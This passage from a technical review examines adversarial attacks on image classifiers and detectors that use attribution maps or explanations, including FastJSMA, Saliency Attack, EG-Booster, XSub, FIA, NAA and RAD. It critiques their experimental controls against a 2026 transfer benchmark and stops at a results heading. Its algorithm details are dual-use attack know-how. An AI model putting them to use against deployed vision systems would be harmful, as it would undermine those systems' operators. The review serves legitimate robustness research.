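JSMA scales badly. In each round, the attacker must score about 307,000 pairs of pixels for an MNIST image, or about 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 image, and run a separate backward pass for each class. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Jacobian with two gradients.

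In FastJSMA, the attacker computes two gradients, each of the loss between the model's real output and a made-up one. Both made-up outputs start from the real output and lower the current class by 1. The one for the suppression gradient usually also raises one rival class by √N, where N is the number of classes, while the one for the excitation gradient raises every other class by 1. The attacker scales both gradients to the same average size, multiplies the suppression gradient by N, adds the two and changes the pixels with the largest totals. They try several likely rivals in turn and stop at the first that changes the label. FastJSMA is therefore an untargeted attack, and Gao and colleagues compare it with an untargeted version of JSMA.

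The paper calls the new score mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, which is too strong, because the new score adds two effects that JSMA multiplies and drops both the sign conditions and the pixel pairs. The factor N also gives the suppression gradient ten times the weight of the excitation gradient on a ten-class problem and a thousand times the weight on ImageNet, where the excitation gradient can hardly affect the ranking. On CIFAR-10, at least, both gradients helped. The attack succeeded on 44.0% of images with both, 35.8% with suppression alone and 30.7% with excitation alone.

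The main comparison used ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The attacker could change 8 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR image, or 196 of about 50,000 in an ImageNet image. Each cell gives the success rate and the time per image.

| Dataset | Random pixels | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6%, 0.003 ms | 43.8%, 11.8 ms | 51.6%, 8.6 ms | 44.0%, 0.34 ms |
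| CIFAR-100 | 15.3%, 0.003 ms | 43.9%, 61.2 ms | 49.8%, 51.1 ms | 45.3%, 0.75 ms |
| ImageNet | 3.0%, 0.008 ms | out of memory | out of memory | 54.9%, 7.9 ms |

FastJSMA matches JSMA at 35 to 81 times the speed. Weighted JSMA still has the highest success rate wherever it can run, as expected from the cat and fox example.

The random-pixel column is the control that the 2015 paper lacked. The gap is large, especially on ImageNet, but the choice of pixels doesn't explain all of it. On CIFAR-10, FastJSMA had up to ten attempts with different rival classes. With a single attempt, its success rate was 35.2%, still more than four times the random figure. Gao and colleagues also don't explain how they chose whether to brighten or darken each pixel in the random baseline, whereas a gradient gives both the location and the direction of the change. A stricter control would pick pixels at random and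 then change each in the direction of its gradient.

They mention several other sparse attacks, such as SparseFool and the One-Pixel Attack, but did not test any of them. The results show that a gradient map is far better than chance at finding a few pixels to change, but not that it is better than other search methods.

### Searching inside a salient region

A black-box attacker can't compute a Jacobian, but may be able to guess which pixels matter. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Saliency Attack* that the bright area of a classifier's gradient map roughly covers the main object in the picture, so they outline that object with a salient-object detector, a separate network trained to find whatever stands out in an image. The detector doesn't use the classifier, so its output isn't an attribution map and would be the same for any classifier under attack. The outlined region covers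 about 35% of a typical image.

The attacker divides the picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and discards everything outside the region. They query the model twice for each block, once with all its pixels raised by 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and once with them lowered by the same amount. They then rank the blocks by how much changing each one narrows the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. They split the best block into quarters, flip the sign of the change on each quarter in turn and keep any flip that helps. They continue down to single pixels or until no smaller block helps, then go back up and try the next-best block. If the label still hasn't changed, they start again with blocks half the size.

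Dai and colleagues tested this attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception v3, another convolutional classifier. They measured the visibility of each perturbation with the most apparent distortion score, which an earlier study had found to be the closest to human ratings, and counted scores of 30 or less as imperceptible. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack changed the label on 92.4% of images, and did so imperceptibly on 85.8%. It altered 3.4% of the pixels on average. Square Attack, a strong query-based method that changes nearly the whole picture, succeeded on 99.6% of images but imperceptibly on only 2.4%.

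Restricting the attack to the salient region accounts for little of this improvement. When Dai and colleagues confined Square Attack to the same region, its success rate fell to 96.0% and its rate of imperceptible successes rose to only 22.8%. The same restriction lowered both rates for Parsimonious Attack, from 98.5% to 96.0% and from 14.8% to 12.6%. With only 3,000 queries, it reduced Square Attack's success rate more sharply, from 98.3% to 87.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the success rate hardly drops.

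A separate test on 1,000 images varied the region and kept the refinement.

| Where the attacker searched | Average queries | Success | Imperceptible success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% |
| Outside the salient region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% |

Refinement over the whole image gives 79.6%. Restricting it to the object adds 6.6 points and uses about a quarter fewer queries, but lowers overall success by 1.9 points. The two searches often ended with the same or nearly the same perturbation, so the unrestricted search tends to find the object anyway, and the restriction mainly speeds it up. Searching the background clearly works less well, even though it is almost twice as large. Dai and colleagues didn't try a random region of equal size, a box in the centre of the picture or a gradient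 map from a surrogate model. Photographers usually put the subject near the middle, so a central box might do nearly as well.

Making the changes imperceptible also takes more queries. Dai and colleagues report that Square Attack needs only tens of queries on average for an untargeted attack on ImageNet, while their own attack needs about 2,000.

White-box attackers can make an attack harder to see in the same way, at the expense of some strength. *CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes a method related to Grad-CAM that produces sharper maps, confined PGD to the regions that its maps marked as important, with an L∞ budget of 12/255. The perturbation became much harder to see and fooled the classifier as often as PGD on the whole image. To first order, a mask can only weaken such an attack, but PGD at 12/255 is usually stronger than it needs to be, so the success rate may not reflect the loss. A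 test with a smaller budget would be more informative.

### When the attacker receives explanations with predictions

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, so an attacker who queries one gets an attribution map from the target model itself without access to its weights.

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses explanations to repair the output of an existing attack. The attacker first runs an ordinary attack such as PGD, then computes a signed attribution for every pixel of the original image with a method such as SHAP, which estimates contributions by blanking out random groups of pixels and measuring how the prediction changes. A positive attribution means that the pixel supports the correct label. The attacker restores each pixel with a negative attribution to its original value, unless that would undo a successful attack. If the attack still hasn't succeeded, they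 add small random changes to the pixels with positive attributions, staying within the budget, until the predicted label changes or no such pixels are left.

EG-Booster needs the same access as the original attack, plus an explanation and many queries, because the attacker checks the label after restoring each pixel. Amich and Eshete present it mainly as a tool for developers, who can meet both requirements when they test their own models.

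In tests on four white-box and three black-box attacks, adding the method raised the share of images that fooled the model by an average of 28.78% for an MNIST network, 6.23% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5.41% for an adversarially trained one, compared with the same attacks on their own. It also reduced the number of changed pixels. In one example, the network still classified a picture of a 9 as an 8 after 7% of the changed pixels were restored.

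These averages overstate what the explanation contributes. EG-Booster keeps every success of the original attack, so its success rate can't be lower, and almost any second round of changes would have raised it a little. Isolating the explanation's effect would require a comparison with a second round that changes randomly chosen pixels and uses the same number of queries. Amich and Eshete justify the restoring step by arguing that undoing useless changes leaves more room for useful ones. That is true under an L2 or L0 budget but not under L∞, where each pixel has its own limit.

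An earlier case study, *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), made a similar comparison. Using explanations to choose features lowered the attacked models' accuracy by a further 13.4% on average. The attack almost always succeeded on a dataset with only yes-or-no features, where a single flip is the largest change possible.

Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSub*, assume an attacker who sees only predictions and explanations and wants to send very few queries. For each class the attacker prepares a "golden sample" in advance, the image whose most important pixel has the highest SHAP value. To attack a picture, they ask for its explanation and replace its K most important pixels with the K most important pixels of a golden sample from another class. The number of queries per picture is small and fixed. Two multipliers, α and β, set how strongly the attacker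 removes the old pixels and adds the new ones:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\delta_x + \beta\,\delta_G$$

Here δ_x contains the values of the picture's important pixels, δ_G contains those of the golden sample, and both are zero everywhere else. Setting both multipliers to 1 gives a plain swap.

On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel fooled the network on 10.3% of images with α = 1 and on 79.6% with α = 100. The paper emphasises the second result, but at α = 100 the attacker subtracts a hundred times the pixel's value, which puts the new value far outside the range an image file can hold. The paper doesn't mention clipping the result to valid values, and with clipping the success rate could be much lower. Extreme values are also easier to detect. Beatrix, a method for detecting tampered inputs, flagged 8.7% of the altered images at α = 1 and β = 10, but 49.3% when β was 100. With α = 1 and β = 3, replacing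 90 pixels fooled the network on 96.0% of images, though the change was visible.

Vu and colleagues have no control that changes random pixels, and none that takes the replacement pixels from an ordinary image instead of the golden sample. They compare their attack with a 28.87% success rate quoted from the EG-Booster paper, which they didn't measure on their own network, so it is unclear what the explanation added. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on a different network, changing eight random pixels changed the label on 7.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which gives a rough baseline. A 10.3% success rate with one well-chosen pixel is probably better than chance, but the attack is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

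*On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest comparison. It starts from a common black-box method that estimates the gradient. The attacker changes the image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and records the difference between the model's two scores. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses as in PGD. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and each pair of queries gives very little information about it.

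Quan and colleagues tilt the random direction u towards the explanation e:

$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

Setting λ = 1 removes the explanation and leaves the original attack, which serves as a control. According to the paper's analysis, lowering λ to 0.1 reduces the variance of the gradient estimate to about 1% of its usual value for the same number of queries. It also biases the estimate towards the explanation, by an amount that depends on how closely e matches the true gradient. The squared bias is about 15% of the gradient's squared length if the cosine between the two is 0.9, but 80% if the cosine is 0.1, in which case the attacker is mostly following the wrong direction.

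With a gradient-based explanation, the attack needed about a tenth as many queries for the same success rate. The attacker uses the map as a first guess at the gradient, including its signs, rather than as a mask. This avoids the main weakness of masks under a dense budget, because the attack can change any pixel.

### Would withholding explanations help?

An attacker who has the model's weights, or a good surrogate, can compute a map even if the defender keeps explanations private. Withholding them can therefore hinder only attackers who depend on queries. Quan and colleagues' result suggests that without a gradient map, these attackers could need about ten times as many queries. That increase matters to a service that charges for queries or watches for long runs of similar images, but it matters less against an attacker with an L∞ budget and no need for stealth, since Square Attack needs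 only tens of queries and no explanation.

An attacker can also build a map by querying the classifier, and a more detailed map takes more queries. Covering a 224 × 224 image with one 16 × 16 patch at a time takes 196 queries and gives a coarse map of the important regions. Salient-object detection gives a similar region without any queries. Estimating a signed derivative for every value takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a colour image of that size. Publishing raw gradients therefore saves an attacker far more queries than publishing a blurred heat map, so a coarse map is probably the better choice for a service that wants to explain its decisions and limit the risk.

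Hiding only the signs of the map's values is a weaker precaution. Quan and colleagues designed a variant of their attack for maps of absolute values, which makes larger random changes where the map is bright. When the map doesn't resemble the gradient, they train a surrogate model to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its labels, then attack using the surrogate's gradients. Another defence, XRand, adds noise to the explanation so that an attacker can't tell which features matter most. Vu and colleagues note that work on this kind of defence has focused on malware detection and similar data. Images are harder to protect because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the importance of one pixel reveals the importance of the next.

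Explanations also leak information about the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that explanations computed by backpropagation can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Quan and colleagues found a larger leak with a modified attack, and showed that explanations also reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. For a service that handles medical or financial records, the leak of training data may be a stronger reason for caution than the pixel attacks, because an attacker can't use a surrogate trained on other data to find out whose records the target was trained on. But companies publish explanations so that users can check decisions for reliability and fairness, and sometimes to comply with data regulations. They would lose these benefits if they withheld the explanations.

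## Does disrupting the features that explanations highlight help attacks carry over to unseen classifiers?

An attacker who can neither query the target nor read its weights has to build the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. The basic iterative attack, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, transfers poorly. When Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran it on ResNet-50 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but twelve other targets on an average of only 21.7%. The usual explanation is overfitting, where the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share.

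Several attacks try to avoid this using attribution maps. They assume that models trained on the same classes rely on similar features, such as the shape of a cat's ears. If so, an explanation of the surrogate shows which features matter to the other models too, and disrupting those features should make all the models less accurate. Attackers have also tried this on object detectors. Nearly all the experiments use an L∞ budget, under which restricting the perturbation to a mask would weaken the attack, so the attacks instead use the map in the loss or to derive directions for the perturbation.

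The direct evidence for the hypothesis is mostly visual. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) shows heat maps of three images for three networks, and *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (Huang and Kong, 2022) shows maps of one image for three networks. The maps look alike, but this may only mean that the networks all respond to the main object, not that they use the same features of it, so transfer experiments are a better test.

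### Pushing the heat maps apart

The most literal approach is to make the surrogate's map change. In the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA), from 2020, the attacker computes the Grad-CAM map H of the clean image x, then looks for a perturbed image x′ that raises the classification loss and also has a different map. In outline, the objective is

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\lVert H(x') - H(x)\rVert$$

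where λ sets how much the map counts relative to the loss.

Chen and colleagues' Attack on Attention (AoA) uses a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for the others. They tried several ways of changing the map h. The best one compares the total size of the map for the correct class with the total for the runner-up class:

$$L_{\log}(x') = \log\lVert h(x', y)\rVert_1 - \log\lVert h(x', y_{\text{second}})\rVert_1$$

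Minimising this shrinks the first total relative to the second. The full AoA loss also includes the ordinary classification loss. Chen and colleagues built the perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other networks. These are the averages over the seven:

| What the attacker optimises | Average success on unseen networks |
|---|---|
| Classification loss alone (PGD) | 44.1% |
| Smaller map for the correct class | 48.3% |
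| Map that differs from the original map | 48.2% |
| Smaller difference between the two classes' totals | 37.8% |
| Smaller log ratio of the two totals | 54.1% |
| Log ratio and classification loss together (AoA) | 57.4% |

The difference and the log ratio use the same two heat maps, but the difference does worse than PGD and the log ratio does 10 points better, possibly because an attacker can reduce the difference by fading both maps. If the totals fall from 100 and 40 to 10 and 4, the difference drops from 60 to 6, but the correct class still has 2.5 times as much support as the runner-up. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ratio helps because the size of heat-map values varies a lot between models.

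The result gives some support to the hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't include a log ratio of the class scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the maps and how much from the ratio. Combined with other techniques for improving transfer, AoA fooled each of 12 unseen networks on more than 85% of images. Chen and colleagues also used AoA to make DAmageNet, a public set of 50,000 perturbed ImageNet pictures for testing robustness.

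### Suppressing important features

Instead of changing the map, an attacker can use it to decide which internal features to suppress. The best-known attack of this kind is the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker picks a middle layer k of the surrogate and asks how much each feature in that layer contributes to the correct class. The obvious measure is the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature, but this gradient is noisy and partly reflects the surrogate's quirks. The attacker therefore makes 30 copies of the image, deletes a random 10% or 30% of the pixels in each, and averages the gradients:

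$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{30}\frac{\partial\, \ell(x \odot M_n)}{\partial f_k(x \odot M_n)}$$

Here ℓ is the score of the correct class, M is a random mask, f is the layer's features and C is a constant that normalises the result. The reasoning is that deleting a few pixels leaves the object recognisable, so gradients that reflect the object should stay stable from copy to copy, while gradients that reflect quirks should fluctuate and cancel out. The attacker then looks for the perturbed image that minimises the weighted sum of the features:

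$$\min_{x'} \sum \bar\Delta \odot f_k(x')$$

This lowers the features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and raises those with negative weights.

A simplified example has a layer with only four features, and three masked copies instead of 30. It leaves out the constant C, which doesn't affect the direction of the attack.

| Feature | Value | Gradient on the clean image | Gradients on the masked copies | Average |
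|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8, −0.7, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | −0.3 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.3 |

With the averaged weights, the loss starts at 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. Suppose the pixel budget lets the attacker either remove feature C or make a mixed change that lowers A by 1, lowers B by 0.5 and raises D by 1. With weights from the clean image, removing C would lower the loss by 1.8 and the mixed change would lower it by only 1.0, so the attacker would remove C. With the averaged weights, removing C lowers the loss by only 0.2, while the mixed change still lowers it by 1.0, to 2.1. If C is a quirk of the surrogate, removing it would not affect a model that doesn't use it.

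An older attack called NRDM uses no weights and pushes the layer's features as far as possible from their original values. In the example, removing C moves the features by a distance of 2 and the mixed change moves them by 1.5, so an attacker using NRDM would remove C too. An unweighted attack also treats raising A the same as lowering it, although raising A would strengthen the correct class.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The comparison attack, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to the basic iterative attack, so each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one.

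| Surrogate and target | Momentum attack | Unweighted features (NRDM) | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 41.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-152 | 29.7% | 31.8% | 64.9% |
| VGG-16 to Inception v3 | 80.3% | 73.6% | 95.7% |

Between the two Inception networks, nearly half of the improvement over the momentum attack came simply from attacking a middle layer. For the other two pairs, almost all of it came from the weights. In a separate test by Wang, Guo and colleagues, averaged gradients did much better in every case than either gradients from the clean image alone or no weights, which is good evidence that averaging matters.

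The figures are somewhat optimistic, though. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the attack worked on the target models. They also deleted 30% of the pixels when attacking ordinary models but 10% when attacking defended ones. A real attacker wouldn't have those test results and might not know whether the target has a defence.

### Neuron attribution

Feature gradients can saturate, just as pixel gradients can. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by extending Integrated Gradients from pixels to the neurons of a middle layer. Its Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) follows a path from a black image to the real one and adds up how much of the change in the output passes through each neuron. The attributions of the neurons in any layer sum to the total change in the output.

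An exact calculation would need close to a million gradient operations at each point on the path. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that two quantities are uncorrelated along the path: how fast the neuron responds to the brightening image, and how fast the output responds to the neuron. The attribution then simplifies to

$$A_j \approx (a_j - a'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_m)$$

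where a is the neuron's activation on the real image, a′ is its activation on the black image, and the x's are n copies of the image at increasing brightness. A neuron that rises from 1 to 4 with an average gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues use 30 copies. They justify the assumption by saying that the early and late parts of a network are independent, which is debatable because both parts process the same image.

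They also tried giving more weight to positive or negative attributions, or to large or small ones. Treating them all equally worked best, in which case the attacker minimises the sum of the attributions. The black image's activations don't change during the attack, so this is the same as minimising the features multiplied by their average gradients, which is FIA's loss. In its best form, then, NAA differs from FIA mainly in averaging over dimmed copies of the image instead of copies with missing pixels.

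The results in the 2022 paper fit this reading for ordinary targets, where the two attacks had similar success rates. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NAA fooled three other ordinary networks on 81.5% of images on average, and FIA on 78.0%. The gap was larger for five adversarially trained targets, where NAA succeeded on 51.4% of images and FIA on 39.4%. Both papers found that attacks on middle layers transfer best. Early layers hold simple patterns that have little influence on the output, and late layers are too specific to the surrogate.

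Later attacks changed how the weights are calculated. In *DANAA*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced NAA's straight path with a curved one that an adversarial process generates. The Random Patch Attack (RPA) averages gradients over images with masked patches of various sizes instead of images with missing pixels. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) calculates weights from the intermediate images that an ordinary attack produces. The aim is to separate features that only the surrogate uses from those that other models are likely to share. The loss treats positive and negative evidence differently.

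### Integrated Gradients as a direction

Another group of attacks keeps the usual iterative procedure but replaces the gradient with Integrated Gradients. In Huang and Kong's version, called TAIG, each step is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\mathrm{IG}(f_y, x)\right)$$

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's value by the average gradient over dimmed copies of the image. Pixel values are never negative, so this multiplication doesn't change the sign, except at fully black pixels, where the attribution is zero. The direction of the step therefore depends only on the sum of those gradients. The attacker changes dim and bright pixels by the same amount, so the attack doesn't use the attribution map's ranking of pixels.

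Huang and Kong suggest that this might transfer because the map may identify features that other networks also use, or because the sum over copies may smooth out the surrogate's quirks. The attack's steps are quite different from those of an ordinary white-box attack. On ResNet-50, they found that the signs agreed with those of the ordinary gradient for 68% of pixels. For a second version of the attack, which follows a random zigzag path that adds noise as well as dimming, the signs agreed for only 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

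MIG adds momentum to the same idea. MuMoDIG extends MIG by starting paths from several baseline images and forcing every path to move steadily in one direction.

### A comparison on equal terms

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the surrogates, targets and settings differ. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues runs more than a hundred attacks under shared conditions. Most of the untargeted attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and ten steps within an L∞ budget of 16/255. The targets are eight standard models (four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four vision transformers) and five defences (an adversarially trained network and four methods that clean the image or add noise to it).

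The table below gives averages calculated from the benchmark's results for individual targets. For a few methods, these differ by some points from the averages printed in the paper. The last column leaves out the surrogate because nearly every attack fools it almost all the time, so including it makes weak attacks look better.

| Attack | How it uses attribution | All 13 targets | 12 unseen targets |
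|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | none | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| ATA | Grad-CAM map in the loss | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| TAIG | Integrated Gradients as direction | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Momentum attack | none | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NAA | feature weights | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| FIA | feature weights | 41.0% | 36.2% |
| MIG | Integrated Gradients as direction | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| DANAA | feature weights | 55.1% | 51.6% |
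| RPA | feature weights | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| MuMoDIG | Integrated Gradients as direction | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| BFA | feature weights | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| MEF | none | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | none | 91.2% | 90.4% |

The early attacks improve little on the baselines. ATA does no better than the basic iterative attack, and FIA and NAA beat the momentum attack by only three or four points on unseen targets. The refined weights help far more, and BFA roughly doubles the momentum attack's success. But MEF and OPS, which use no explanation, do better still. MEF searches for perturbations in flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. OPS applies random transformations to the surrogate and random changes to the perturbed image.

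FIA's advantage in the benchmark is surprisingly small given the 2021 results. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, Wang, Guo and colleagues measured 85.3% for FIA and 57.2% for the momentum attack. In the benchmark, which used the smaller ResNet-50 as the surrogate for the same target, FIA reached 40.2% and the momentum attack 37.4%. The budget and number of steps were the same, but the different surrogate, its training or the choice of layer could explain the gap. Any of these would mean that FIA's success depends heavily on details that an attacker would have to get right without seeing the target.

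The averages also hide large differences between targets. FIA beat the momentum attack by 13 points on VGG-16, another convolutional network, but did slightly worse on ViT, a transformer, with 12.6% against 14.5%. This is consistent with FIA finding features that convolutional networks share with each other but not with all transformers. BFA reached 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT, so its weights carry over to transformers much better than FIA's, though still imperfectly. OPS reached 90.6% on ViT.

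The attacks differed little in their success against the adversarially trained network. The basic iterative attack scored 39.7% and BFA scored 44.6%. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including labels that would have been wrong without any attack, and such errors probably account for most of both figures. Even OPS reached only 60.9%.

### Shared features or averaged gradients?

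Some of the guided attacks in the benchmark have close counterparts that average gradients without using an explanation, so we can check whether the explanation or the averaging helps attacks carry over to unseen classifiers.

The clearest comparison is between MIG and the Scale Invariant Method (SIM), which averages the ordinary gradient over copies of the image at different brightness levels. Huang and Kong's algebra implies that Integrated Gradients from a black baseline should give nearly the same directions. The two attacks have the same average success rate, 47.9%, and their results differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 targets. It seems safe to say that MIG transfers because it averages gradients over dimmed copies; interpreting the average as an attribution map adds no measurable benefit.

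FIA and NAA can also be compared with similar attacks that don't use feature weights. MaskBlock, which averages ordinary gradients over copies of the image with masked blocks, fools unseen classifiers on 36.9% of images, compared with 36.2% for FIA. SIM, which uses dimmed copies as NAA does, succeeds on 43.5%, compared with 36.9% for NAA. Turning the averaged gradients into feature weights brought no gain in either pair. The comparisons are inexact, because FIA and NAA compute their weights once from the clean image, while MaskBlock and SIM compute new gradients at each step.

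RPA's result, however, suggests that carefully chosen weights contribute something that simple averaging with masks doesn't. Much like MaskBlock, RPA averages over images with masked patches, but it uses the result as feature weights and reaches 57.3%, about 20 points more. BFA's result also supports this, since its weights are meant to separate shared features from the surrogate's own. The hypothesis that models share features worth attacking is still reasonably well supported, but the benchmark undermines the idea that an attacker needs an explanation to find them.

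Some good accounts of transfer don't involve explanations. MEF's success fits the view that a perturbation in a flat region of the surrogate's loss is more likely to work on a slightly different model. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that perturbations transfer better when they have more local invariance on the surrogate, meaning roughly that they still work when shifted slightly relative to the image. Changing the surrogate can also improve transfer a great deal. The DRA attack fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of the data, and it averages 86.4% across the 13 targets without using a map.

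Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories, since an attacker can often combine them. A feature-weighting attack that does worse than an image transformation might still improve it. In the 2021 experiments, PIDIM, a combination of two techniques that use no explanation, transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 70.5% of images, and adding FIA raised this to 87.8%. Results were less consistent against defended targets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, FIA alone fooled an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 87.8% of images, and adding a similar set of techniques lowered this to 74.7%. Adding BFA's weights to OPS would show whether explanations still help the strongest current methods.

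The ranking is also harder to interpret because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. Many recent attacks compute gradients for many copies of the image at every step, while FIA needs 30 gradients at the start and one more per step. An attacker with plenty of computing time would have little reason to prefer FIA, but the table doesn't show which attack is best for a fixed amount of computation.

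Most of the results also depend on a single surrogate. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates and refine the result with a few queries, criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring how the choice of surrogates affects transfer, and the same concern applies here. The gap between BFA and the momentum attack is large enough that it would probably persist with another surrogate, but the small differences between FIA, NAA and the momentum attack might not.

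### Targeted transfer

The results above are all for untargeted attacks. Suppressing a cat's features may be enough to stop a model from recognising it, but doesn't show the attacker how to make the model output "fire engine". When Wang, Ge and colleagues ran BFA as a targeted attack with 300 steps, its average success fell to 4.3%, or 2.5% excluding the surrogate.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adapts the feature weights to this goal by computing one set for the target class and another for the original class. The attacker starts from an image that an ordinary targeted attack has already perturbed. They average feature gradients for the target class over randomly masked copies of this image, as in FIA, and smooth the result so that it highlights whole regions. They compute the weights for the original class in a similar way, then adjust the perturbation to strengthen the target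 class's features and weaken the original class's.

Feature space fine-tuning, an earlier method with the same design, averages 13.3% targeted success across the benchmark and 6.3% on unseen targets alone. That is better than BFA but far below L2T, which uses no explanation. In L2T, the attacker learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and this brings average targeted success to 56.6%. Even L2T reaches the chosen label on only 0.2% of images when it attacks the adversarially trained network.

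## Can suppressing a detector's relevance map make other detectors fail?

A relevance map explains one output, which is enough for a classifier attack such as AoA. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker has to suppress many candidate predictions at once, so the map of a single box is a poor target. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with AoA, instead computes one joint map for many boxes. Its attack, RAD, changes the image to suppress this map on a surrogate detector. RAD was meant to transfer better than earlier attacks with imperceptible perturbations, most of which had reduced the mAP of unseen detectors by only 5 to 10%.

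### One map for many boxes

RAD extends a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation for classifiers, called softmax-gradient LRP. To explain class t, this method gives every output a starting relevance R that depends on the predicted probabilities p:

$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_j = -p_t\,p_j \ \text{ for every other class } j$$

The relevance map for a target class starts with the derivatives of that class's probability with respect to the scores before the softmax. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1, the map for "cat" starts with 0.21 for "cat", −0.14 for "dog" and −0.07 for "fox". These values sum to zero, so the relevance of a part of the image that supports all three classes equally tends to cancel out.

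The relevance then passes back through the network in proportion to each input's contribution, counting only positive weights. In the earlier example of a neuron with relevance 1 and contributions of 3 and −1, the inputs now receive 1 and 0 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. A second rule covers layers whose values can be negative.

For a detector, Chen and colleagues replace the single target with a set of selected outputs, each of which is a class probability for some box. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of the selected outputs, the starting values are

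$$R_s = p_s(1-p_s) \ \text{ for each selected output } s, \qquad R_j = -\bar p\,p_j \ \text{ for every other output } j$$

Suppose the attacker selects "person" in one box, with probability 0.9, and "dog" in another, with probability 0.6. Each selected output starts with a relevance of p(1 − p), which gives 0.09 for "person" and 0.24 for "dog". The two selected probabilities average 0.75, so an unselected output with probability 0.2 starts with −0.2 × 0.75 = −0.15. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, a selected output with probability 0.99 starts with only about 0.01, so the most confident detections count for little in the joint map.

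### The attack step by step

The attacker runs ten rounds against the surrogate, which is YOLOv3 in the main experiments. In each round, they run the current image through the detector, select the 20 outputs with the highest confidence, compute the joint map and take the gradient of the map with respect to the pixels. They repeat the gradient calculation on dimmed copies of the image, dividing the pixel values by successive powers of two, and average the four results. This averaging is the Scale Invariant Method (SIM) from attacks on classifiers. With g as the averaged gradient, the update is

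$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(x_k - \alpha\,\frac{g(x_k)}{\lVert g(x_k)\rVert_1 / N}\right)$$

where N is the number of pixel values, α is 2 and the L∞ limit ε is 16 levels out of 255. Unlike in PGD, the attacker divides by the average size of the gradient instead of taking its sign, so pixel values move by two levels on average, and further where the gradient is large.

Computing a gradient requires a loss that is a single number, but Chen and colleagues define the loss as the map itself and don't specify how to reduce it to one number. The choice matters because both propagation rules keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. If the attacker added up the map's signed values, the sum would equal the total at the output, and the loss would depend only on the detector's class probabilities. Adding up absolute values, as in AoA, would make the loss depend on where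 positive and negative relevance fall in the image.

### Results on eight unseen detectors

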